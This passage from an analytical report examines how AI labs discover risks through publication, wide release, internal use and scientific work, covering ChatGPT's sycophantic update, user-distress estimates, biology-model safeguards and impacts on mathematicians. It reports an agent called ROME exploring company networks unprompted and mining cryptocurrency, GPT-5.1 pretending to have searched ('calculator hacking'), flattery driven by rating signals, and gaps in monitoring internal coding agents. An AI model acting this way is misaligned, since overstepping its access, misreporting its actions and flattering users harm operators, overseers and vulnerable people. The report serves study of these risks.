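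Only 5 conference papers were about model organisms, the deliberately misbehaving models that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect. The low count is consistent with that prediction, but companies' incentives can't fully explain it, because most of the conference papers came from outside the big labs. A count of conference papers also excludes the work on model organisms that Anthropic has published on its alignment site.

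The Future of Life Institute avoids some of these problems by asking experts to judge research instead of counting it. Its July 2026 index includes technical safety research as one of four indicators of "existential safety". Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind a D, and Meta and xAI an F. These grades also cover the labs' strategies and internal monitoring. Reviewers questioned the labs' reliance on interpretability and on monitoring a model's written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". The index has no matching indicator for research on harm to users.

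### From papers back to attention

A count of papers depends on how many studies a lab completes, how many of those it publishes, and how many of the published ones the search finds. Suppose Birch, the invented chatbot company, completes ten studies of emotional dependence. Its lawyers allow it to publish two, and a keyword search finds one. A university completes and publishes two studies, and the search again finds one. Both have a count of one, although Birch completed five times as many studies.

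Labs have reasons to publish a smaller share of their work on some topics than on others, so their published papers may not show how much they study each risk. Publishing an advance in robustness could teach attackers what to avoid, and publishing a way to make models more honest could help a competitor. Stein-Perlman calls counting papers a crude way to measure the value of a lab's safety work because it ignores their quality. A study that changes how a lab trains its models counts the same as one that nobody uses.

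Publication policies can also change suddenly. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell more steeply between 2023 and 2024 than did that of the other large publishers in their sample. They connect this with reports that the lab was holding back research for competitive reasons and with its growing responsibility for Gemini. Its researchers could have published less about a risk in 2024 than in 2023 even if they were just as concerned about it.

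Companies sometimes study harm to users without publishing what they find. The AI Disclosures Project cites Facebook, which researched how its algorithms harmed users and kept the findings from the public. Someone counting Facebook's papers would have wrongly concluded that the company hadn't noticed the harm.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. It explained that it already had research under way on emotional reliance, but had not yet made this work part of its process for releasing models. That process also had no test for sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's researchers had therefore recognised a danger close to the one users discovered, but the people deciding on the release had no results from them to consider.

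## What wide release reveals and what it misses

OpenAI's tests missed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, and users helped expose it within three days. This is roughly how OpenAI expects iterative deployment to work: the company learns from each release how to make the next one safer. If labs do learn about risk from their users, a lab with hundreds of millions of users should notice dangers that a lab without them overlooks.

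### What OpenAI expected from GPT-3's users

In June 2020, OpenAI began letting outside developers and researchers build on GPT-3 through an online service. In OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), Miles Brundage and seven colleagues compared the abuses they had expected with those they found.

OpenAI had paid particular attention to influence operations, in which a government or other group secretly tries to sway public opinion. It therefore wrote its early rules, and built its first systems for detecting abuse, largely with misleading political content in mind. For Codex, a model that writes computer code, the company worried about malware.

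OpenAI stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3. Some were producing spam for dubious medical products, and others were role-playing racist fantasies. The staff hadn't foreseen some of these abuses, and those they had foreseen were more common than they expected.

OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier influence operations had used long misleading articles. After a pilot study, staff found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. They came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk.

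This is good evidence that release can correct a lab's threat models. It is weaker evidence that influence operations were rare, because propagandists try to sound like ordinary citizens, which makes their posts harder to recognise than advertisements for miracle cures. OpenAI also admitted that it had responded more slowly to abuses for which it had no clear policy, as Ocasio's theory would predict.

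All of these cases involved people misusing the model. Brundage and his colleagues didn't describe anyone who followed the rules and came to harm. OpenAI's customers at the time were mainly developers, whose own apps often stood between OpenAI and the person reading GPT-3's answers, so the company could catch a spammer more easily than it could notice that a reader had become dependent.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

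The best argument for learning from release is that it produces far more conversations than testing does. Suppose a chatbot gives a certain harmful answer in one conversation out of 100,000. The chance of seeing that answer at least once in *n* test conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the rate at which it occurs. For 1,000 test conversations, the chance is about 1%. But a billion conversations after release would contain about 10,000 of these answers.

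| How often the harm occurs | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 conversations | Chance of seeing it in 1 million | Expected cases in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | Nearly 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 10% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 0.1 |

These figures assume that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. Testers often choose difficult prompts instead, which makes them more likely to find problems they have already thought of but may not help them find others.

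In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, looked for a way to predict rare failures before release. A model may refuse 999 times to explain how to make a poison gas, then explain it on the thousandth. The researchers measured how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each of many questions, tracked how the risk from the worst question grew as they included more questions, and extended the trend. Using 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their forecasts about misuse. This method could warn a lab about a danger it hasn't yet seen, but only if researchers know which behaviour to look for and can write questions like the ones people will ask.

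In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's newer method. They took real conversations between people and an older model, removed the last answer from each, and had a new model write another. A third model then checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across several versions of GPT-5, when the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, they had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

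GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Nobody was looking for this "calculator hacking", but Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of the replayed conversations would also have uncovered it before release. They badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would do it, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the actual rate was 35.2. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it can't expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000.

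OpenAI can replay millions of recent conversations because it has a popular chatbot, so its users are a source of knowledge about risk. A lab without a chatbot could probably also learn a good deal from another company's users. When Williams and colleagues repeated their work with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. However, they tested this only on OpenAI's models, and the people in WildChat had been using ChatGPT.

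### When more conversations don't help

Having more conversations to review doesn't help reveal a harm that no single conversation contains. Suppose someone talks to a chatbot every night for six months and gradually stops calling friends. Each answer is kind and accurate, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time finds nothing wrong, even across a billion conversations like these.

To notice this harm, a lab would have to connect one person's conversations over time, learn something about that person's life away from the screen, and compare the person with similar people who didn't use the chatbot. Williams and colleagues replay old conversations but generate only one new answer each time, so they can't show how a person and a new model would influence each other over several months.

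Catastrophic misuse is different because one conversation could be enough to cause it, so the first case may be the disaster. Under a standard statistical rule, if something hasn't happened in *n* attempts, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3 in *n*. A lab that has handled a billion conversations without a catastrophe can't rule out three in the next billion. Even this assumes that the model and its users stay the same. A new model may give an attacker a step that the old one couldn't, and attackers look for weaknesses. They can also divide a dangerous request into innocent-looking parts, as the person with forty chemistry questions did at Birch, the invented chatbot company.

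### How ChatGPT became too flattering

The flattering version of ChatGPT should have been much easier to catch than dependence that develops slowly or a single attack, because the flattery was common in ordinary conversations. OpenAI gave two accounts of what went wrong, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller one.

OpenAI trains a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several *reward signals*, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

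OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. For example, someone who has decided to quit a job may enjoy hearing that the plan is brilliant and press the thumbs-up button, but the button can't record how they feel about the decision three months later.

OpenAI then tested the updated model. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for some time but had no test for it. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

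The test results were good but a few experts were uneasy, and OpenAI decided to release the update. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The release started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring showed that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, ChatGPT was encouraging their anger, confirming their doubts and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

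Users' ratings helped cause the model's flattery, and their approval in the small trial helped hide it. Their complaints later helped reveal it. What a lab learns from its users therefore depends on what it asks them. A trial that measures whether people like a model is badly suited to finding flattery, because people tend to like being flattered.

The sudden change also made the problem easier to notice. If ChatGPT had become a little more flattering each month, fewer people might have complained, because they wouldn't have had a recent version that was clearly less flattering to compare it with. OpenAI could have learned that such a problem was possible without releasing the update, since Anthropic's papers on sycophancy had already described it.

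But the release did teach OpenAI about how people used its product. OpenAI said it had come to recognise how many people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. It promised to make this use a bigger part of its safety work, to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's personality stop a launch. In Orlikowski and Gash's terms, OpenAI's technological frame had changed, because the company had partly revised its idea of what people used ChatGPT for.

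### The few people who rely on ChatGPT most

Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already released two linked papers on emotional use that spring, before the update. Sandhini Agarwal, one of the people who had written about misuse in 2022, worked on both.

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of loneliness, affection and dependence, so no employee had to read the conversations. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months.

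Even among these heavy users, most people rarely or never showed most of the signs. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in over half of their conversations. An average over every user would have hidden this small group. But Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had changed these people or something else in their lives had, such as a divorce or bereavement.

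*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial the team ran to investigate further. They asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 completed the study. The team randomly assigned each participant both a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked).

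People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less, and showed more dependence and compulsive use, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier scores. Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, but these advantages faded with heavier use.

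The link between time spent with the chatbot and loneliness is the most worrying result, but the trial can't show that one caused the other. The researchers randomly assigned the voices and topics, but participants decided how long to talk. Someone having a bad month might have talked for longer because of it. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. On average, participants became slightly less lonely, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain this.

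The trial also included nobody like Birch's customer who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day. Its heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. A short trial with volunteers is least likely to include the extreme users whom OpenAI can find in its own records.

A university could have run the trial, but unlike a lab with its own users, it would have struggled to find 6,000 heavy users and follow their conversations. OpenAI had evidence from both studies before the flattering update, but its release process didn't yet use it.

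### Counting users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many people were in trouble. The percentages are small, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, a figure that Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* attributes to Altman. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the first two percentages in the table into numbers of people, and the same calculation works for the third.

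| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so we can't add the rows together. The estimates could also be far off, because when real cases are rare, false alarms can outnumber them, as would have happened with OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. Suppose 400,000 users were planning suicide. A detector that found all of them, but also flagged one in every thousand other users, would report about 1.2 million people, two-thirds of them wrongly. Missed cases would lower the estimate. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

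The figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are ill or in crisis, and talking to a chatbot may have helped some of them. To measure the harm, OpenAI would need to know how these people would have fared without ChatGPT.

But the estimates help explain why a model can do well in a small trial even though it is dangerous for some people. A trial with 1,000 typical users would include, on average, one or two who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If the model gave them harmful responses and pleased everyone else, its average rating would hardly change.

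OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health clinicians to improve ChatGPT's answers in these conversations, and estimated that unsatisfactory answers became 65% to 80% less common. It also decided to test future models for emotional reliance before release. The clinicians often disagreed about what a good answer was, with any two agreeing only 71% to 77% of the time.

This is the best example so far of the causal chain working as described. OpenAI's users supplied evidence, and OpenAI brought in specialists who helped it test for a danger that its earlier release process had missed. Legal pressure may also have played a part. The Australian Psychological Society reported that month that a family was already alleging that ChatGPT had guided their teenage son to take his own life. A company facing such a claim has good reason to hire clinicians whether or not it believes in learning from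 its users.

### Similar harms under different promises

If a lab's promise determined which harms its products caused, Google's chatbot should have had different problems from OpenAI's. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index includes reports of serious incidents at several companies, many of them allegations that no court has ruled on.

| Company | Reported harm | Who raised it | Company's response |
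|---|---|---|---|
| Google | A father alleges that Gemini drew his adult son into a romantic relationship and drove him to take his own life | The father, in a lawsuit | Gemini said it was an AI and referred the son to a crisis hotline many times |
| Meta | New Mexico alleges that Zuckerberg approved letting minors use companion chatbots for romantic and sexual purposes | The state's attorney general, in court filings | The state chose documents selectively and gave an inaccurate picture |
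| xAI | Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 of children | Outside researchers | It first blamed users, then announced restrictions |

Google and OpenAI both face claims that a chatbot contributed to a user's death, although they have promised different kinds of benefit. Google's history is an even better test, because its promise stayed much the same while its products changed. For most of its existence, DeepMind had no public chatbot, so it had no chatbot users who could be harmed. Once Google had put Gemini in front of hundreds of millions of people, it faced much the same problem as OpenAI. Exposure to users therefore seems to matter more than the promised benefit.

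This is partly a truism, since a company can't harm users it doesn't have. It matters more whether having users makes a company pay attention to the harm. The evidence on that is less encouraging, because in all three cases the public learned about the problem from outsiders. After a wide release, families, journalists and state governments may learn about a risk as quickly as the lab does.

The Grok images also show why a lab can't rely on its users to report harm. A user who asks for a sexualised picture of a classmate may be satisfied with the result, and the classmate who is harmed may never have used Grok. Many of these images appeared publicly on X, where researchers could count them. Outsiders can't see a private conversation with Gemini, so they may hear about it only after a family goes to court.

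Even when staff recognise a danger, the company may not act on it. According to the New Mexico filings, Meta's integrity staff repeatedly warned against the companion chatbots. If so, Meta's leaders overruled people who had noticed the risk. At xAI, investigators found that people could still make the images in the separate Grok app after the company announced its restrictions.

OpenAI had a similar failure before an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in 2026. Months earlier, 12 OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the police. OpenAI closed the account but didn't contact the police, and the attacker opened another. The company said at first that the account hadn't shown a credible or imminent plan, which was its threshold for contacting the police. Altman later apologised,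 and OpenAI made its criteria more flexible.

If the reports are right, OpenAI had found one dangerous person among hundreds of millions of users, which is very hard to do at that scale. It lacked a rule that would have led it to act on the warning. OpenAI could learn from this case and change its rules only after eight people had died.

Promises might still affect what companies do with such evidence. OpenAI published estimates of how many users were in distress, and Windows Central's writer knew of no AI company of that size that had done so before. A company that defends early release as a way of learning has a reason to share what it learns. But OpenAI also had a lawsuit to answer and a reputation to repair, so the published estimates are only weak evidence that its promise led it to publish them.

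### Models that only employees use

A danger can also arise before a model is released, when there are no public users to report it. The Future of Life Institute describes an incident at the Chinese company Alibaba, whose researchers were training an AI agent called ROME. The agent explored the company's networks without being told to, opened a connection to an outside computer, and used some of Alibaba's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The research team didn't notice, but a company firewall flagged the unusual traffic.

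*Internal deployment*, a lab's own use of its models, creates similar risks. Employees often use a model before any public release, and may let it work on the lab's code and computers. If it sabotages research or copies itself elsewhere before then, whatever the lab learns from the public release will come too late to prevent it.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that many of its employees were already using the model when outside testers finished their safety tests. The institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use begins. In its reply, OpenAI accepted that internal deployment becomes more dangerous as models get better at hacking. It said that another AI model monitors its internal coding agents, including their written reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious behaviour. In October 2026, however, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's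 monitoring of its internal agents.

A lab can learn something about a new model from its employees' use of earlier ones. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees coding with GPT-5.4 to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave. Another model made up a realistic result for each command GPT-5.5 issued, because letting GPT-5.5 act on real systems might have caused the damage they were trying to predict. Once the simulating model could consult the original session, the code and records of past commands, a judge could no longer reliably tell its results from real ones. GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most of the categories they measured.

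But 120,000 sessions is a small sample compared with ChatGPT's public use. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions has about a 70% chance of appearing in a sample that size, and one that occurs once in 10 million has about a 1% chance. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in what models can do. OpenAI's planned automated researcher could bring such a jump, since it would do work that earlier models couldn't.

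Hassabis's plan to keep general AI in the laboratory would make the period of private use much longer, so scientists would depend even more on noticing failures themselves.

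## What science-first work reveals and what it misses

Scientists who share a system only with each other have to notice its dangers without the public's help. In 2021, the organisers of a Swiss conference on new science and weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company, to talk about how someone could misuse AI in its field. The next year, Urbina and Ekins, two of the company's employees, wrote with two outside co-authors that the possibility of such misuse had never occurred to the company's team.

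The team had spent decades using computers to improve health. Their software predicted which compounds would be toxic so that chemists could avoid them, but that knowledge is dual-use. To prepare for the conference, the team checked on a computer whether their tools could be used for harm, and found that they could. They made none of the compounds. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the team later briefed the White House science office.

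At Alder, the invented drug-discovery lab, a toxicologist raised this problem at a weekly meeting. The real company had the expertise too, but nobody there raised the problem until an outsider asked. The team hadn't thought of it even during projects on Ebola and neurotoxins. They associated security with people who handle dangerous materials, and they worked on computers. In Orlikowski and Gash's terms, they saw their software through a medical frame.

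When the team of scientists looked for precautions their field could copy, they pointed to GPT-3, a general tool sold by OpenAI. The company had first restricted it with a waiting list, and still protected it with content rules, a filter and monitoring.

This is one company's account of a risk it overlooked, and such accounts get more attention than companies that considered misuse early and didn't say so. But it does show that people can work with something dangerous every day, for good reasons, without seeing the danger.

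### What has changed since 2022

Governments now take the subject more seriously. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, Teran (2026) describes the first serious bipartisan American legislation to require DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what customers request.

In 2022, a specialised biology model was mostly useful to specialists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes leading labs, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that general AI agents are getting better at planning and carrying out work across specialised tools. Together, an agent and a biology tool may have abilities that neither shows when a lab tests it alone.

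Agents that can operate narrow tools weaken part of Hassabis's case for those tools. A protein model can't plan a week's work, but an agent that operates the model may be able to. Combining the two also leaves a gap in responsibility for testing. The lab that tests the agent may never try it with a particular biology tool, and the university group that built the tool may have no reason to test agents.

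### How DeepMind assessed AlphaFold 3

DeepMind began thinking about biosecurity earlier than the drug company did. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) dates that work to 2020, in the early days of AlphaFold, when few people were discussing AI and biosecurity.

For AlphaFold 3, an ethics and safety team worked with the AlphaFold researchers and outside experts to list the possible risks and benefits and judge how likely and how large each was. An internal safety council then reviewed the assessment. Over the whole AlphaFold project, DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts in fields from virology and DNA synthesis to national security. It also compared the model with what scientists could already get elsewhere, including a public database that contained structures from viruses.

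Griffin and colleagues concluded that AlphaFold 3 didn't materially increase risk compared with other advanced, readily available structure-prediction tools. They distinguished it from design tools, which propose new proteins, but acknowledged that AlphaFold had helped advance protein design.

DeepMind offered most of AlphaFold 3's abilities free through a website and blocked a small number of viral protein sequences. It described the block as a trial for more powerful future models. It kept the list short because a broad filter could also stop someone working on a vaccine.

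In Ocasio's terms, biosecurity had a channel here. John Jumper and Pushmeet Kohli, who led the science, were among the eight people who signed the account, so the question had reached the people building the model. But the company was explaining on launch day why its own product is safe, and the account gives only how many experts there were and their fields, not where they disagreed.

Labs can also miss a growing risk if they compare each new tool only with the previous one. If each tool adds 5% to the risk, a lab could fairly call that increase immaterial, but ten releases would raise the risk by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). DeepMind's own earlier releases helped set the baseline against which it judged AlphaFold 3.

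### AlphaGenome's terms of use

Less is publicly documented about AlphaGenome, which predicts how changes in DNA affect the way cells use their genes. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026), scientists could at first use it only through an online service for non-commercial research. More than 3,000 scientists used the service, sending about a million requests a day. In January 2026, Google DeepMind let people download the model.

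AlphaGenome's access conditions mainly concern commercial use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* forbid users to share the model with commercial organisations. To download the model from Hugging Face, users log in, fill in a form and accept the terms. The site processes requests immediately, which leaves little time to check who is asking.

There may have been less to check with AlphaGenome than with AlphaFold 3. The paper *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* covers only human and mouse DNA, and the limits it discusses are mostly scientific, such as weaker predictions about distant parts of the genome. Google DeepMind may also have assessed the model privately, but outsiders can follow much less of the reasoning behind its release than they can for AlphaFold 3. A lab that has noticed a type of danger in one model won't necessarily explain how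 it considered that danger in the next.

### Safeguards on 1,196 biology models

Most people who build AI for biology work at universities, so DeepMind is unusual. If working in biology made people alert to biological risk, we should see signs of that in the models they build.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. The research group Epoch AI searched for papers, used language models to extract details from them, and checked by hand every model that appeared to have a safeguard. It counted filters on harmful outputs, restrictions on access and the removal of dangerous sequences from training data. Only 3.2% of the models had any safeguard. The survey also includes large general language models, and its percentages imply roughly these numbers:

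| Type of model | Models | With any safeguard | With a risk assessment before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large general language models | 22 | 21 | 18 |
| Other biology models | 1,174 | 17 | 12 |

Almost all models from companies that sell chatbots have safeguards, but models built specifically for biology almost never do. One exception is Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, whose developers left some sequences from viruses and other pathogens out of its training data.

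The difference probably makes biologists look more careless than they are. Many of the specialised models do something fairly harmless, and only trained scientists can use them well, whereas anyone can ask a chatbot a question. A four-person university group can't pay for a safety team. Epoch AI also relied on what papers reported, so it would have missed any unreported precautions. It didn't judge whether the safeguards work, and some are easy to remove.

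A risk assessment can be as simple as talking to a biosecurity expert before release, but about 99% of the specialised models had no documented assessment. Knowledge of biology evidently doesn't lead developers to assess risks by itself. Large AI companies have safety staff, laws to follow and reputations to protect, and all of these seem to matter more than knowing biology.

### Whether DeepMind saw the danger in chatbots sooner

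A science-first lab could still have an advantage with its general models if its biologists warned the people building chatbots of risks. DeepMind is a good lab to check for this because it started work on AlphaFold early.

In the summer of 2021, about a year after that work began, DeepMind researchers finished a long list of the harms that language models could cause. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) discusses the use of these models for disinformation, fraud, surveillance, and writing code for cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, but its chapter on malicious use doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons. The researchers left these out because they excluded risks that depended on abilities several years away, and the language models of 2021 were poor at science. Still, the lab's early interest in biosecurity didn't produce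 an early public warning about chatbots.

In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) notes that until about May 2025, AI companies said their models lacked dangerous capabilities. By late August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their best models might have dangerous capabilities in biology. These announcements came within about three months, too short a period to show whether AlphaFold gave Google DeepMind a head start.

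Google DeepMind's report also contained almost no information about its safeguards against biological misuse. Stein-Perlman judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published reasonable outlines of theirs, with decent evidence that they were robust. A lab may have good reasons to keep such details private, so the omission is better evidence of how open Google DeepMind was than of what its biologists knew.

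Working in biology does seem to have helped Google find responses. In Ocasio's terms, a company that builds biology tools has more answers available. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs' *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes more than 15 partnerships over the previous year. In-house biologists help to test Gemini. Google is adapting its watermarking technology so that DNA manufacturers can recognise AI-generated sequences, and is exploring whether AlphaGenome could help to identify new pathogens. Isomorphic has set up a unit to design medicines quickly during an outbreak. OpenAI also wants society to have such defences, but would find it harder to supply them from its own laboratories.

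Most of these are plans and early projects, and they also advertise Google's products. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) notes that the effort fits the system of government-backed testing that Hassabis had proposed the same week. Owen Larter, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, told Axios that the leading labs are "in agreement" on the need for rigorous testing before release. If so, biological risk has become one of the dangers that every lab hears about, whatever it set out to build.

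### Harms that DeepMind foresaw without users

The evidence that fits the causal chain least well comes from the same 2021 list. DeepMind's researchers had a great deal to say about people who trust a chatbot too much, even though DeepMind had no public chatbot. On the simplest version of the chain, they should have had little to say about that risk.

Weidinger and colleagues described 21 risks and labelled each one as already observed or only anticipated. Three years later, when Google had already launched Gemini, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, went further into what happens when people rely on an AI that plans and acts for them. Between them, the two groups foresaw many of the harms that families and journalists later reported:

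| Harm to a user | Example or description | When DeepMind researchers discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | A chatbot blames a hangover for symptoms that need emergency care | 2021, already observed |
| Reinforced false beliefs | A model makes someone surer of an opinion that has no support | 2021, already observed |
| Encouragement to harm others | A chatbot invents research in favour of violence between partners | 2021, already observed |
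| Poor replies about suicide | A chatbot answers the question and doesn't suggest a helpline | 2021, anticipated |
| Misplaced reliance for therapy | A chatbot tells an anxious person that it is a qualified therapist | 2021, anticipated |
| Manipulation and excessive use | People reveal their feelings, and a company uses them to build an addictive app | 2021, anticipated |
| Emotional and practical dependence | An assistant becomes a companion or counsellor that someone can't easily do without | 2024 |
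| Loneliness and disorientation | People live among human-like assistants and are worse off for it | 2024 |

Weidinger and colleagues managed this mostly by studying other people's systems. They drew on research about voice assistants and customer-service bots, news reports, and an experiment in which doctors tried out a medical chatbot built on GPT-3. They also used work from linguistics, AI safety, and studies of race and gender. A lab without users can therefore learn from other organizations' users if its staff read widely enough.

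Some of Weidinger and colleagues' reasoning didn't depend on having users. They argued that a model that is right 99% of the time could be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to trust the more accurate model. Suppose someone asks the worse model ten questions, notices several mistakes and stops using it. The same person might ask the better model 1,000 questions, stop checking the answers, and act on ten that are wrong.

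Neither study could estimate how many people would become dependent, or show that signs of dependence would cluster in a small group of heavy users, as OpenAI and MIT did in 2025. Gabriel and 56 co-authors, most of them at Google, recognised this limit. They described an "evaluation gap", in which developers test the model alone and learn too little about how people and the model interact over time. They called for the kind of research that OpenAI's large user base later made possible.

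Other researchers took up the warnings. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that combines many lists of AI risks, used a version of Weidinger's taxonomy as its first framework, partly because researchers had cited that taxonomy and related papers so often.

### Whether the warnings changed Gemini

Google began offering Gemini while some of these researchers were still writing about assistants, so the company had the knowledge in-house. Public evidence doesn't show how much of that knowledge reached the product.

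Gemini's reported behaviour fits some of the advice. In the case of the man whose father is suing Google, the company says Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The 2021 list had criticised a model for failing to suggest a helpline and warned about systems that seem human. But by the time of that case, any large company would have known to add such replies, even without a paper from its own researchers.

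In the same paper, Weidinger and colleagues cited an experiment in which people responded socially to a human-like chatbot even though they knew it wasn't human. If that is right, these replies reminding a lonely person that Gemini is software may do little to weaken their attachment to it. Someone at DeepMind had therefore identified this weakness years before Google relied on the safeguard in its defence.

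The manipulation threshold that Google DeepMind added in 2025 is the clearest sign that research of this kind affected its rules, but the threshold doesn't cover users who become dependent on Gemini without anyone intending it. Hassabis, who ran the lab throughout, didn't mention harm to individual users in his July 2026 essay.

DeepMind's researchers deserve credit for noticing the harms, but whether Google acted on what they noticed is an open question that only its internal records could settle. A pre-release test for emotional dependence that cited the 2024 study would be strong evidence that their foresight mattered, as would minutes of a launch meeting at which one of the study's authors asked for a delay.

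### What discoveries can do to scientists

A lab that sees discoveries as the benefit of AI may also overlook harm to the people who used to make them. In his essay, Hassabis looks forward to a "new golden age of scientific discovery" and asks what meaning and purpose people will have, but he doesn't mention what might happen to scientists in particular.

In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, who they say have the most at stake personally. The survey received 268 replies from nearly 60 institutions, according to DeepTech's Chinese report on it, *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). Almost 70% of the respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three-quarters said the speed of AI was draining their motivation. According to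 Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% expected more difficulty finding an academic post.

More than half of those who used AI in their research said they disliked using it, yet over 60% paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents, or some 46 people, were spending $200 a month ($2,400 a year) on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, often out of a student's stipend. DeepTech attributes much of this spending to fear of falling behind colleagues who use the best models. These mathematicians are OpenAI's customers as well as its competitors, and a company that looked only at its subscriptions would mistake them for satisfied users.

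The survey can't show how many young mathematicians feel this way. It began as a questionnaire for one department at MIT and then spread, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Those who said they might leave may also end up staying. But the replies came in before an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, so the mood may have worsened since.

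That proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, which a computer has checked but people don't yet understand. A mathematician who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 24 years to finish. This lack of understanding is a problem for the science itself, because mathematicians usually want a proof to explain why something is true, and they use that explanation to find the next result. A lab that counts solved problems would record a complete success even though mathematicians don't yet have that explanation.

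OpenAI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is well defined. The five experts who reviewed the proof complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that the earlier work on which it rests "is not properly credited". This might annoy a senior professor, but a young physicist may have spent four years on a step that the proof uses, and a hiring committee that reads only the proof will never see that physicist's name.

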